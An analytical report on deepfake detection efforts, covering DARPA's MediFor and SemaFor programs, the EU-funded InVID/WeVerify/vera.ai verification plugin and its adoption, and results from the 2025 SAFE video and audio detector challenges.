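DARPA planned two phases of 18 months and one of 12, with evaluations every eight months. In the first phase, detectors had to catch 80% of fakes while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of genuine items. The targets tightened to 85% and 8% in the second phase, and to 90% and 5% in the third. For comparison, Turek gave a figure of 60% for people trying to spot deepfakes. The material also became harder, moving from single news articles and social media posts to collections of articles about one event.

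According to DARPA (2021), Kitware, Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley, each led a team that built the algorithms. Lockheed Martin led the integration team, which had to combine the algorithms' results into one prototype and explain them to analysts. Five organizations studied what attackers might do. Among them, Google contributed knowledge of threats to large internet platforms, and the chipmaker NVIDIA supplied media generators. PAR Government Systems was in charge of test data and evaluation.

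DARPA kept some of these roles apart. The evaluator could not build or integrate algorithms, and no institution could both build and integrate them. Organizations studying threats could also build detectors, but only with a plan for managing conflicts of interest. These are good rules for any funder to copy, because a team that writes both the detector and the test can unintentionally fit one to the other.

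Turek also built the handover into the contracts. Lockheed's team had to approach possible customers early and help them try the system, and the evaluator had to collect data that outside researchers could eventually use. But Route Fifty's *DARPA's disinformation detector* (2019) reported that DARPA would treat the program's activities as controlled technical information, which is unclassified but which contractors may not share. DARPA exempted the base algorithms. Secrecy makes it harder for forgers to practice against a detector and for outsiders to check whether it works. DARPA's public announcements about SemaFor include no scores, so they don't show whether the teams reached the 90% target.

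### The bet on the forger's mistakes

SemaFor's central argument was that defenders had an asymmetric advantage. According to DARPA, someone making a fake would have to get every semantic detail right, while a defender would need to find only one error, or very few. This depends on how often generators make mistakes. Suppose a fake story has *n* details that software can check, and a generator gets each right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

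share of fakes with at least one error = 1 − *pⁿ*

If each fake has 50 details and the generator gets each one right 95% of the time, about 92% of fakes contain an error, and SemaFor's target of catching 90% looks reachable. If the generator is right 99.9% of the time, only about 5% of fakes contain an error, so even a program that found every error would miss about 95% of them. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors aren't, so the exact numbers matter less than how sharply the detector's advantage shrinks as generators improve.

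Running many checks also increases false alarms. If each of the 50 checks wrongly finds an error in 1% of genuine stories, and one error is enough for an alarm, the system will flag about 40% of genuine stories. Keeping that to 5% would require each check to be wrong about no more than one genuine story in a thousand. Requiring several errors for an alarm would reduce false alarms but let more fakes through.

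Turek justified the bet in 2021 by saying that it was "currently" very difficult for generators to get all the semantics right. Generators have since improved a great deal, and DARPA's stock example of mismatched earrings comes from an earlier generation. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) lists free-form video from a text prompt, and single models built for several kinds of media, among the main advances since 2023. If one model produces a whole story, its words and pictures are probably less likely to contradict each other. A forger can also ask an ordinary AI model to look for contradictions and fix them before publishing.

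SemaFor moved away from a purely semantic approach. In its budget request for 2025, quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, DARPA called statistical detection successful but no longer sufficient by itself, and described the program as developing both semantic and statistical algorithms. According to Kitware's *DARPA SemaFor*, the company's image classifiers rely on frequency-based features, which are statistical traces. DARPA gave no detection rates for newer generators when it announced the handover, so there is no direct measure of how much of the semantic advantage remained.

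The argument is still strongest when the content of a fake can be checked against facts about the real world. Software with reliable information about yesterday's weather in Washington, or about how a particular senator moves, can catch a fake that gets these details wrong, even if the generator has improved. The argument is weakest for a short phone call in a cloned voice, which may contain almost nothing to check.

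### What the programs cost

The figures for 2017 and 2018, and the sum requested for 2019, come from DARPA's 2018 budget document. The other figures come from the Congressional Research Service. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and each fiscal year starts the previous October.

| Fiscal year | MediFor | SemaFor |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19.1 | – |
| 2018 | 28.9 (planned) | – |
| 2019 | 17.5 (23.0 requested) | – |
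| 2020 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| 2021 | – | 17.6 (planned) |
| 2023 | – | about 22 |
| 2024 | – | 18 (requested) |

If DARPA spent what it planned in 2018, MediFor cost about $71 million over four years, plus whatever it spent in 2016. The four figures for SemaFor, which leave out 2022, add up to about $67 million, but two of them are plans or requests. Together the programs probably cost well over $140 million.

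DARPA said it requested less for 2019 because development was winding down and the focus was moving to testing how useful MediFor was to transition partners. These tests were to include real operational data. Research budgets normally shrink at this stage, but it meant that funding fell just as the partners were beginning to find out what they needed changed.

### Handing the work over

DARPA began handing SemaFor's work over to the public about six months before the program ended. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) announced a catalog of open-source tools for researchers and companies, and said the two programs had produced hundreds of analytics and methods. It also announced AI FORCE, a series of open contests to build models that could distinguish fully AI-generated images from authentic ones, including authentic ones that people had edited without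 AI. This was a narrower problem than analyzing the invented protest story, because contestants didn't have to examine text or recordings or judge anyone's intentions.

In November 2024, two months after SemaFor ended, DARPA told potential contractors that it was working with a major news outlet and a company that served Hollywood. Workshops were under way to assess commercial uses for "semantic technologies for analyzing media", a step well before buying a product. DARPA didn't name either company or SemaFor, but the description fits the program.

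The same presentation helps explain why selling the research was hard. DARPA compared what its contractors emphasized with what 1,000 private investors had said mattered to them. The contractors emphasized technology most, then the military mission and contributions to research, while the investors cared most about the team, then the business model and the product. One of DARPA's remedies was to place an entrepreneur in a research team for at least a year.

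In March 2025 DARPA made a cooperative research and development agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), DSRI would manage AI FORCE, announce the results and award research grants at academic conferences. Under this kind of agreement a US agency can contribute staff and facilities but not money, so DSRI presumably had to find the money for the grants elsewhere. DSRI was a sensible choice because its business is testing products, and a detector needs new tests for as long as people use it.

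Two months later, DARPA gave a commercialization contract to Aptima, an American company that works on human-machine teaming and training for the military. Biometric Update reported that Aptima had to identify markets, develop prototypes for use outside classified or military settings, and plan how to approach governments, civil society and companies, while Aptima described the task as exploring commercial pathways. Both sources call Aptima SemaFor's test and evaluation lead, a role DARPA had given to PAR in 2021, and it isn't clear when or how that changed. An evaluator is a sensible choice to sell the tools because it should know which ones work. But once Aptima has a commercial interest in them, buyers should have someone else check its test results.

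| Step | What it was meant to provide | What DARPA confirmed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog, March 2024 | Open-source tools | Release of the catalog | Upkeep and number of users unclear |
| AI FORCE, March 2024 | Repeated contests | Still running in March 2025 | Unclear |
| DSRI agreement, March 2025 | Management of AI FORCE; research grants | Signing of the agreement | Grants unconfirmed |
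| Aptima contract, May 2025 | Markets, prototypes and customers | Wish to commercialize the tools | Product and sales unconfirmed |

An unconfirmed grant or product may still exist, but evaluators would need a list of grants from DSRI and a list of customers from Aptima before counting either step as a success.

### Who has used the tools

Public statements about MediFor and SemaFor name many partners but hardly any users. Around 2021, Turek told GovCIO Media that the program was working with transition partners in the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, federal law enforcement and the Department of Health and Human Services. He didn't say that any of them used the tools in their daily work. The clearest link to a specific office is to the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign disinformation. DARPA's 2021 announcement gave the consulting firm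 Accenture Federal Services the job of assessing whether SemaFor's tools would be viable there.

By March 2025, DARPA said it had been "actively transitioning" SemaFor's technologies to the US government since the program ended, but it named no agency or tool. Biometric Update suggested that Aptima's work "could" lead to uses in newsrooms, on social media and in browser extensions.

Kitware comes closest to describing actual use. It says its algorithms from the program were instrumental in uncovering Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that published propaganda on copies of Western news sites. But the company is describing its own success, and it doesn't say who ran the software, what the software found or whether investigators would have missed it otherwise.

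None of these statements establishes adoption, meaning regular use by people outside the team that made the tool. Intelligence agencies may well use the tools without saying so. A funder with secret users could still publish figures such as how many agencies run a tool each month or pay for its upkeep from their own budgets.

### What lasted

Some of the code is public through the catalog, but detectors still need updating after publication. According to its website, *What is Semantic Forensics?*, the catalog will be updated continually as new capabilities become available. An organization outside DARPA hosts the site, so access to the catalog depends partly on that organization. When Turek described the program in 2019, he listed ease of updating among the challenges for algorithms that customers had taken over.

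The test data more clearly stayed in use after MediFor ended. NIST turned the yearly challenge into OpenMFC, which is open to organizations worldwide. NIST neither charges nor pays teams to take part. Its website offers an evaluation plan from 2022, so the contest lasted at least two years longer than the program. The data includes a record of how each fake was made, which is expensive to produce and remains useful for studying older kinds of editing. The data is much less useful for judging detectors of current AI images, because it dates from 2020 or earlier.

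Companies that worked on the programs are still in business, but none clearly exists because of DARPA's funding. Kitware and Aptima both had other work. The programs' most visible legacy is a group of laboratories that kept working on detection for years. The organizations that led SemaFor's four algorithm teams had all taken part in MediFor's 2020 challenge, Berkeley apparently through a joint entry with Kitware.

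Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* describes a MediFor team from seven universities in the United States, Italy and Brazil, led by the engineer Edward Delp. In the 2020 challenge, a joint entry from Purdue and the Politecnico di Milano had the best result for videos without metadata and came second for images. Purdue then led a SemaFor team. New York University, another member of Delp's group, joined SemaFor to study threats, so researchers who had spent years on detection could help DARPA think about how to defeat detection.

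Kitware entered MediFor's challenges and then led its own SemaFor team. It says it published nearly 50 peer-reviewed papers through SemaFor and says it released datasets for testing detectors. It has since started working on AI-driven social engineering, the kind of manipulation used in the bank frauds. Outsiders can check the papers and datasets more easily than Kitware's part in the Doppelganger case, and other researchers can build on them whether or not anyone buys the software.

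The University of Naples was part of both programs. In his 2019 presentation, Turek credited Naples and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute with a network that reads an image's noise fingerprint and produces a heatmap of suspicious areas. In the 2020 challenge, the Information Sciences Institute's entry, "noiseprint", was the best at locating manipulated regions, though it scored only 0.25. DARPA (2023) introduced Luisa Verdoliva, a professor at Naples, as one of SemaFor's researchers. DARPA's public descriptions confirm that the university took part but don't include how much money it received, so they can't show how much of the laboratory's later research depended on the programs.

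## Building verification tools with their users: the Horizon projects

The European Union gave grants to three successive projects, InVID, WeVerify and vera.ai, that paid journalists to help build verification tools. Their best-known result is a free browser plugin for checking pictures and videos. Its use is much better documented than that of anything from MediFor or SemaFor. The University of Naples, which took part in both DARPA programs, also supplied image detectors to vera.ai.

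### Three grants and one plugin

InVID aimed to help newsrooms find, check and license amateur videos. CERTH, a research center in Greece, coordinated it, and the partners included AFP, Deutsche Welle and several technology companies. The final summary on CORDIS lists four products: a dashboard for finding newsworthy videos, a full web application for verifying them, a mobile app, and a plugin with only some of the verification tools. AFP's developers released the plugin in July 2017, midway through the project. One of them, Denis Teyssou, told MediaShift (2017) that the team wanted feedback from journalists elsewhere.

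WeVerify cost about €2.9 million, of which the EU agreed to pay up to €2.5 million. Ontotext, a Bulgarian software company, coordinated it. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit partner, lists the other partners as AFP, Deutsche Welle, CERTH, the University of Sheffield and the Greek software company ATC. According to CORDIS's *Digital solution to tackle online disinformation*, the key outcome would be an open-source platform for verifying content collectively, with a premium version for newsrooms and a blockchain-based database of known fakes. The plan mentioned the plugin's users mainly as people who could help test the results. But *WeVerify Recap*, a retrospective by Deutsche Welle's innovation unit, singled out the plugin as extremely successful. A funder who had paid only for the central product in each plan might not have funded the one that journalists adopted.

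The third project, vera.ai, added more AI to the existing tools. It had 14 partners: eight research institutions, two companies, two news organizations, a non-profit and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) (Papadopoulos, 2025, *vera.ai*). Britain's innovation agency and the Swiss government also contributed money, so the project cost more than the EU grant. The EU had funded the first two projects as "innovation actions", which are meant to be close to the market, but it funded vera.ai as research. DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* stresses that the partners never intended every result to become a finished product.

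Sources differ on when the projects ran. Deutsche Welle dates InVID from January 2016 to December 2018, while *InVid Project*, a page by project partner webLyzard, gives an end date a year earlier. WeVerify's grant covered December 2018 to November 2021, but Deutsche Welle has also given the project's dates as 2019 to 2022, perhaps because some work continued after the grant. vera.ai began on September 15, 2022. *Dissemination and Outreach Activities Report* (Spangenberg and Gentil, 2025) gives its extended end date as October 30, 2025, while EBU's *And that's a wrap!* gives October 31.

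Most of these differences are trivial, but the dates show a gap of nine and a half months between the second and third grants. The plugin stayed available throughout, though a tool that depended entirely on project staff might not have.

### Checking a video with the plugin

The plugin's first purpose was to save time. Journalists used to check a video by taking screenshots and uploading each one to a search engine. The plugin automates this by extracting keyframes (still images that represent the different shots in a video) and sending them to several search engines.

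Suppose someone posts a video that supposedly shows a flood in Porto this evening. A journalist could check it as follows:

1. Right-click on the link and open the video analysis, an option that Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to* (2019) describes. For some platforms, this brings up contextual information about the post.
2. Extract the keyframes and choose one with a recognizable building.
3. Search for that frame. Bellingcat, a group of online investigators, lists Google, Bing, Yandex, TinEye and Baidu among the engines available. Using several helps because they don't all index the same pages.
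4. Suppose one engine finds the same scene in a news report from another city four years ago. Enlarge the frame with the magnifier and compare the shop signs.
5. Search the Database of Known Fakes, a collection of published fact-checks, in case someone has already debunked the video.

The journalist can now say that the video is old and shows another place. A deepfake detector would not have helped, because the video is genuine and only the caption is false. The journalist also doesn't have to judge the pixels, and can show readers the earlier report as proof.

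The newer functions do look for AI-generated content. AFP first gave a synthetic image detector to selected testers in October 2023. In *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms*, Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues (2025) explain that several models each score an image and that the user sees the "best" score on a gauge, where 70% is the threshold for a generally reliable warning. If "best" means highest, adding models will catch more fakes but also produce more false alarms. If five models each wrongly flagged 2% of genuine photographs, and their errors were independent, the gauge would wrongly flag almost 10%. Real models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.

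The plugin also stores images that score 70% or more. If someone later submits a similar image that gets a low score, perhaps because a social network has compressed it, the plugin shows the earlier result. This keeps a detection useful as a fake spreads, but it can also repeat a false alarm, a problem that Teyssou and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved. The older models also gave meaningless scores for images in WebP, a common format on the web, because developers hadn't trained them on it.

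The plugin's video detector looks for swapped or animated faces and charts its score over time. According to the Chrome Web Store's *Fake news debunker InVID WeVerify VeraAI*, the plugin's detector for cloned voices comes from an American company, Hiya, rather than from the EU-funded research. The vera.ai project also produced a detector for synthetic speech, but the partners put it into Truly Media, a commercial verification platform.

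Fact-checkers also asked for signed metadata. In August 2025 AFP enabled the plugin to read C2PA records, which can show that an image came from a generator such as Adobe Firefly. This defense came from working with users, since the Commission had not asked for this kind of provenance in any of its three calls on disinformation.

The Assistant, run by Sheffield, is meant for people who don't know which tool to choose. It takes a link, extracts the text, pictures and videos, and recommends tools. It also highlights signs that a text may be unreliable, but it detects some of them poorly. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores, which fall when a classifier misses cases or flags cases wrongly. The classifier for 23 persuasion techniques averaged 24 out of 100 across nine languages when each technique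 counted equally. A highlighted sentence is therefore worth reading more carefully, but the highlight is poor evidence that the writer is manipulating anyone.

### How many people use it

The published figures measure different things. CORDIS's *Fighting online disinformation with trustworthy AI solutions* gives no time period for the "community" of users in vera.ai's original plan, whereas most later figures are weekly.

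| When | Users | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeVerify's plan | More than 2,700 | Community of users | CORDIS |
| End of InVID | More than 9,800 | Users worldwide | CORDIS |
| vera.ai's plan | More than 53,000 | Community of users | CORDIS |
| February 2022 | 57,000 | Weekly users | DW Innovation |
| February 2022 | 71,000 | Monthly users | DW Innovation |
| September 2025 | 150,000 | Weekly active users in Chrome's data | Teyssou and colleagues |
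| Early 2026 | More than 160,000 | People using it each week | DW Innovation |

Deutsche Welle's weekly figure nearly tripled in four years, but it probably counts browsers in which the plugin was installed and active, whether or not anyone clicked on it, because that is what browser stores normally count. The figures for February 2022 fit this explanation, because the weekly number was 80% of the monthly one. If the figures counted only people who opened the plugin when they came across a suspicious video, the monthly number would be much larger than the weekly one.

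The figure for use of the Assistant is much lower. Milner and colleagues counted 18,106 requests from its page in all of 2025, or about 350 a week, which is roughly one for every 430 of the plugin's 150,000 weekly users. About 31% of the requests ran into errors when the software tried to extract the content, in some cases probably because users had submitted faulty links. Requests grew during the year, and people can use the plugin's other functions without opening the Assistant, but the gap is still too large to treat the weekly user total as a count of verifications.

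The older search functions probably account for much of the rest. Deutsche Welle gave the combined reverse image search as one reason for the plugin's popularity in 2022, before AFP added the synthetic image detector. According to the store's listing, only registered users can use the detectors for synthetic images and cloned voices, and Bellingcat describes the same restriction for deepfake videos. Most of the growth can't have come from these detectors unless a very large number of people registered. AFP could settle the matter, because it runs software that records how people use each tool, although users can opt out.

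There is better evidence of regular use by professionals. Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a world conference of fact-checkers in 2025. About 61% said they used the tool often or very often, and average satisfaction with the Assistant was 3.56 out of 5. The respondents were a favorable group, since they had chosen to attend a conference on fact-checking and many worked for AFP or Deutsche Welle, which helped build the tools. But others came from outside organizations, including Al Jazeera and the German news agency dpa. That is enough to count as adoption, though it doesn't show how widespread adoption is.

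### Fact-checkers in the loop

vera.ai's plan described a "fact-checker-in-the-loop" method with two purposes. Fact-checkers would help design the tools, and their work would also keep the AI models up to date. The partners intended to draw on tens of thousands of real items that people had checked in the plugin and Truly Media. In principle, this solves a problem that a laboratory can't solve alone. When a new generator appears, fact-checkers see its output in real posts, establish by other means which items are fake, and send developers labeled examples for retraining.

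The design work is the easier part to verify. Deutsche Welle and the EBU held workshops and evaluation sessions with more than 50 participants from journalism, design and academia. Papadopoulos counts more than 400 stakeholders and end users in the project's evaluation as a whole, presumably including people who had less contact with the developers. According to EBU (2023), the evaluators examined individual features rather than entire tools, using methods such as interviews, diaries and tests in normal working conditions.

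Participants' comments led to specific changes. The Database of Known Fakes used to have its multilingual search on a separate screen. After the sessions, Ontotext merged it with the ordinary search and let users see and select the translations of their search terms. The speech detector gained slower playback and an explanation of each segment's score. AFP noticed that people skimmed the image detector's results and could misread them, so it put a short conclusion above the individual models' scores.

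Some of the feedback is harder to act on. *vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media* (Tsabouraki, 2025) reports that users wanted to know why a detector had produced its result, and that they lost trust when a result contradicted what they expected. If journalists believe a detector only when its result matches their expectations, it adds little to their own judgment. Explanations could help, but only if they reflect what the model responded to, because an invented but plausible reason could make a false alarm more convincing.

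AFP protected users from some errors by releasing detectors in stages. A new model went first to AFP's own developers, then to the rest of the consortium, and then to selected outside users. Teyssou and colleagues explain that users who see too many false alarms quickly lose trust and may never return. Staged release costs little compared with training a model, and a funder could require it of any project that plans to release a detector to the public.

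The loop's second purpose was to keep models up to date. When the project ended, the plugin didn't yet have a working system for sending back users' corrections, although its users were by far the largest group of potential contributors. AFP was still exploring how to collect their reports of wrong results and use them to refine the models. Sheffield had built a chatbot that could take feedback on the image detector, but it wasn't yet public. Developers may have retrained other models with help from experts.

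### Who keeps the tools running

Deutsche Welle counts 23 tools and services that the partners created or improved during vera.ai. Teyssou and colleagues also count 23, but of components added to the user-facing tools, so the two lists may differ. In September 2025 the partners explained how they would maintain the four main tools.

| Tool | Maintained by | Plan after the grant | Expected source of money |
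|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin | AFP | Free, with new features | AFP and new funding |
| Assistant | University of Sheffield | Free for at least three years | Sheffield; applications for British and EU grants |
| Truly Media | ATC and Deutsche Welle | Commercial service, with a new design | Customers and research projects |
| Database of Known Fakes | Ontotext | Public version with selected content | Ontotext; possible EU grants or commercial work |

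The plugin has the clearest record since then. Its listing shows version 0.90, dated April 13, 2026, whereas the last version before the grant ended was probably 0.87, from August 2025. In March 2026, Milner and colleagues were still working on the Assistant and developing a version for Firefox, which AFP had stopped supporting because maintaining two sets of code was too complicated. For vera.ai as a whole, CORDIS's *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools* reports that the partners have continued to support and improve the tools, but it doesn't discuss each of the 23.

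Each owner has a different reason to maintain its tool. AFP runs a large fact-checking operation, so its staff benefit from the plugin. Truly Media has paying customers, including Reuters' fact-checking team, but ATC aims it at medium-sized and large media organizations rather than individual journalists. Ontotext wants a demonstration to show potential customers, which gives it a reason to keep the database online but not necessarily complete. The database had grown to about 190,000 searchable claims by 2025.

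The plugin also depends on organizations that AFP doesn't control. AFP maintains the interface, but many of the demanding calculations run on other partners' servers. If CERTH stopped paying for its servers, some functions would fail even though the plugin was still in the store. A funder that wants a tool to last therefore needs a maintenance commitment from the owner of every service behind it.

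Social media companies can disable a function too. X withdrew data access in July 2023, which made the plugin's social network analysis obsolete, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, which supplied data on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. AFP rebuilt the analysis to work with data that users collect themselves. CERTH gave up a component for processing videos from newer platforms because of similar restrictions. These tools stopped working because platforms changed their rules, not because forgers improved, and the same can happen to any verification tool that relies on a platform's data.

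No single named project has taken over from vera.ai. Deutsche Welle pointed to two projects already under way, news polygraph and AI-CODE, and to several due to begin later in 2026, which it didn't name. ATC, CERTH and Deutsche Welle are all partners in AI-CODE, which is developing AI services for media professionals and uses results from vera.ai.

### Tools with less to show

InVID's team built the dashboard, the full verification application and the mobile app under the same grant as the plugin, yet none of the three is among the four main tools in vera.ai's final report. Their owners may have reused the technology elsewhere, but the later grants paid for improvements to the plugin, which had the advantage of being free and working inside a browser that journalists already had open.

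Other EU-funded projects built tools for the general public. *PROVENANCE* (2021) describes a plugin that placed icons beside items in a user's Facebook feed to warn about doubtful content. Whether a warning appeared also depended on the user's interests and digital literacy. AI4Debunk, a later Horizon project, planned a plugin that would notify people when they viewed material that fact-checkers had already debunked.

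A plugin that checks everything in a feed will produce a higher proportion of false alarms than one that checks only the suspicious items journalists submit. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. If 30% of what journalists submit is fake, almost nine in ten alarms will be correct. If one item in a thousand in an ordinary feed is fake, fewer than one alarm in fifty will be correct. Matching items against published fact-checks should cause fewer false alarms, but it can't catch a fake that nobody has checked yet.

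EDMO describes seven projects in its cluster on AI and disinformation, but the ready-to-use tools it recommends to professionals are the plugin and Truly Media, both with components from vera.ai. It doesn't recommend AI4Trust's platform for monitoring news and social media or TITAN's chatbot, which was built for citizens rather than professionals. This doesn't necessarily mean that their makers have abandoned them. The plugin had been gaining users for about five years before vera.ai began, whereas a project that starts with a new product has to attract its first users and find someone to maintain the product within a single grant.

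The Commission's formal targets did little to distinguish a popular tool from an unused one. vera.ai aimed to add more than ten new or improved components to its tools, and it added 23. It also met all its outreach targets, which covered its website, social media, talks, publications and training events. The partners could meet such targets through their own activity, even if hardly anyone used the tools. Independent experts and the Commission also carried out a final review of WeVerify in February 2022, which Deutsche Welle called "well-received", and the Commission chose the vera.ai proposal soon afterwards. That is some evidence that reviewers valued the work. A target for completed verifications per month, broken down by function, would have been more informative, and AFP already had the software to collect much of the data.

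## Testing whether detectors still work

Journalists who use the plugin and analysts who inherited SemaFor's tools both need to know whether a detector works on a fake from a generator its developers had never seen. The best published evidence comes from the 2025 SAFE challenges, which the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) sponsored after taking over DARPA's AI FORCE contests. NIST and the British Home Office have also run tests, but NIST's published results cover older text generators and the Home Office has released no scores.

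### What a fair test needs

Developers can easily raise a detector's score, often by accident, without making it more useful. They usually do this by training on material that resembles the test, which is why MediFor's 2020 winner did so much better on its own images than on NIST's. Hiding the test data helps only partly, because a team that can submit without limit and see its score each time can keep adjusting its detector until it fits the hidden items. Organizers therefore need to limit submissions and hold back some material on which teams get no feedback.

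The test also needs fakes from generators that are missing from the teams' training data, because each generator leaves somewhat different traces. A detector that has learned the traces of five generators may do very well on those five and badly on a sixth. The fake and genuine clips must also show similar subjects, because if the fakes show dragons and the genuine clips show traffic, a detector can succeed by recognizing dragons.

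Social networks shrink and recompress uploads, so a test on original files will overstate how well a detector works on clips shared there. Organizers should process genuine files the same way as fakes. Otherwise they can't tell whether recompression makes a detector flag genuine files, and a detector might score well just by flagging recompressed ones.

Finally, each team should have to fix its threshold before the test. Suppose a detector gives fakes scores between 0.6 and 0.8 and genuine videos scores between 0.2 and 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. If compression lowers every score by 0.2, the AUC is still 1.0 because every fake still scores higher than every genuine video. But the fakes now score between 0.4 and 0.6, so a user who keeps the old threshold will miss about half of them. Organizers who pick the best threshold after seeing the answers would not notice this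 problem.

### The SAFE video challenge

SAFE's video challenge met most of these conditions. According to Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, about a dozen teams made more than 600 submissions over 90 days without receiving any of the test data. The teams uploaded their software, and the organizers ran it on identical hardware with no internet connection. Each team could submit three times a day.

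The genuine clips came from 21 kinds of source, including dashcams, wildlife cameras, lectures, talk shows and footage from before the digital age. The fakes came from 13 generators, among them Veo 2, Kling 2.0 and Runway Gen-4 Turbo. For ten of the generators, the organizers took a frame from each of 100 genuine videos, had an AI model describe each video, and gave all ten the same frames and descriptions. The organizers report 6,000 clips in total, but the numbers they itemize add up to about 4,600.

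During the contest, teams saw their scores for ten of the genuine sources and six of the generators, under anonymous labels, but the final ranking covered all sources and generators. Each detector had to label every clip as genuine or generated, using a threshold its team had chosen, and give each clip a score so the organizers could calculate AUC. In a second task, the organizers applied 14 kinds of processing to a sample of genuine and generated clips.

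| Detector | AUC, untouched | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged | AUC, processed | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Naples | 0.93 | 84% | 12% | 0.82 | 66% | 18% |
| Politecnico di Milano | 0.92 | 86% | 16% | 0.77 | 82% | 41% |
| Sungkyunkwan University (DASH) | 0.88 | 77% | 10% | 0.79 | 71% | 25% |
| Sungkyunkwan University (LEmma) | 0.88 | 81% | 17% | 0.77 | 74% | 34% |
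| Truebees | 0.85 | 66% | 12% | 0.72 | 59% | 27% |
| Older detector, for comparison | 0.74 | 68% | 32% | 0.64 | 44% | 25% |

The top two teams came from universities that had worked on MediFor. Their detectors failed in different ways after the clips went through ordinary processing. The Naples detector mainly missed more fakes. The Milan detector caught almost as many fakes as before but flagged 41% of genuine clips instead of 16%, which would make it useless to most newsrooms. Its AUC dropped from 0.92 to 0.77, but a buyer couldn't tell from that drop alone which problem to expect.

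Trapeznikov and colleagues call the detectors' success on unfamiliar generators surprising, with some reason, since the Naples team had not trained on any of the 13. Still, the top five teams averaged an AUC of 0.94 on the six generators they got feedback on and 0.84 on the other seven. Feedback may explain part of the gap. The seven also included some unusual systems, such as one that animates a person from an audio recording and one that simulates indoor workplaces. But among the seven, the average was only 0.77 for Seedance 1 Pro, an ordinary video generator that was relatively new at the time, and 0.98 for Runway Gen-4 Turbo.

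A detector can also do poorly on some kinds of genuine video even when its average score is high. The Milan detector had an AUC of 0.92 overall but 0.49 on dashcam footage, which is no better than guessing. An insurer that wanted to check dashcam clips from accident claims would need to test the detector separately on that kind of footage.

Every kind of processing lowered the scores. In the second task, the top five teams averaged an AUC of 0.88 on untouched clips, 0.77 after recompression in the common H.264 format, 0.74 after blurring and 0.72 after the organizers added noise. Most of these changes barely affected how the clips looked. The average was lowest, at 0.62, when the organizers filmed a clip playing on a screen, which any forger can do. These figures are rough because each covers only 78 fake and 84 genuine clips, few enough that chance alone could move one team's AUC by about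 0.08 in either direction.

### What the winner's error rates mean in practice

The Naples detector caught 84% of untouched fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of genuine clips. If one video in 1,000 on a social network is fake, then

share of flags that are right = (0.001 × 0.84) / (0.001 × 0.84 + 0.999 × 0.12) ≈ 0.7%

In a set of 100,000 videos that includes 100 fakes, the detector would catch 84 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 12,000 genuine videos. If a fact-checker used it at the same error rates on a queue that was half fake, most of the flagged videos would be fake.

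| Where | Condition of the video | Flags that are right | Unflagged videos that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network, 1 in 1,000 fake | Untouched | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Social network, 1 in 1,000 fake | Processed | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Fact-checker's queue, half fake | Untouched | 88% | 15% |
| Fact-checker's queue, half fake | Processed | 79% | 29% |

The rows for processed video use the winner's rates from the second task, 66% and 18%. These rates are probably more realistic for both users, since fact-checkers mostly receive clips that have already circulated online. For the fact-checker, a flag is decent evidence that a video is fake, but a pass is weak evidence that it is genuine, because nearly three in ten of the videos that pass would be fake. The fact-checker still needs the keyframe searches and other checks.

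A social network could set a stricter threshold than the Naples team did. The contest ranked detectors on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine items passed, so teams had no reason to put avoiding false alarms ahead of catching fakes. But for even half of the network's flags to be right, the detector would have to flag at most about one genuine video in 1,200 while still catching 84% of fakes. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no entry could operate at a false positive rate below 1%, and even 1% is about 12 times too high. They conclude that internet-scale detection is still far off.

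### Cloned voices

SAFE's audio challenge, also held in 2025, went further by including deliberate attempts to evade detection. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes three tasks: detecting untouched synthetic speech, speech after compression or similar processing, and speech that the organizers had disguised. The test used 21 sources of genuine speech and 13 speech generators. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions in the first round, and the Politecnico di Milano won the challenge.

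| Fake recordings | Fakes caught | Genuine recordings passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 79% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Processed | 67% | 93% | 0.80 |
| Disguised | 39% | 92% | 0.66 |

The winner's balanced accuracy was 0.71 on speech processed to resemble a phone call, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which implies that it caught about half of the fakes. This is the relevant result for a bank worried about a call from a fake chief executive. For the most elaborate disguise, the organizers added car noise and echo, played the result through a loudspeaker and recorded it again. The winner then caught only about a quarter of the fakes. The organizers chose the disguises by testing them on their own detectors, so a real fraudster might use less effective ones, but none of the steps needs special skill.

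The organizers processed and disguised only the fakes. The test therefore measured how many altered fakes the detectors missed, but not whether they would flag a genuine recording as fake after car noise or echo was added. In this respect, it was less fair than the video challenge.

The winner was also much less reliable on one set of Arabic recordings. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.62, and it flagged about 55% of genuine clips as fake, compared with 5% overall. The organizers suggest this is because developers train their detectors mostly on widely used languages with plenty of data. A police force or newsroom that works in Arabic would get little use from this detector, even if its average accuracy is high.

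All the teams improved greatly during the contest. The winner's first submission had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, and no team's first attempt reached 0.65. Some early entries may have been tests of the submission system, but the improvement also depended on feedback that real users don't get. A bank, for example, doesn't find out each day which of its calls were fake. The first scores may therefore be closer than the final ones to how a newly installed detector would perform on unfamiliar material.

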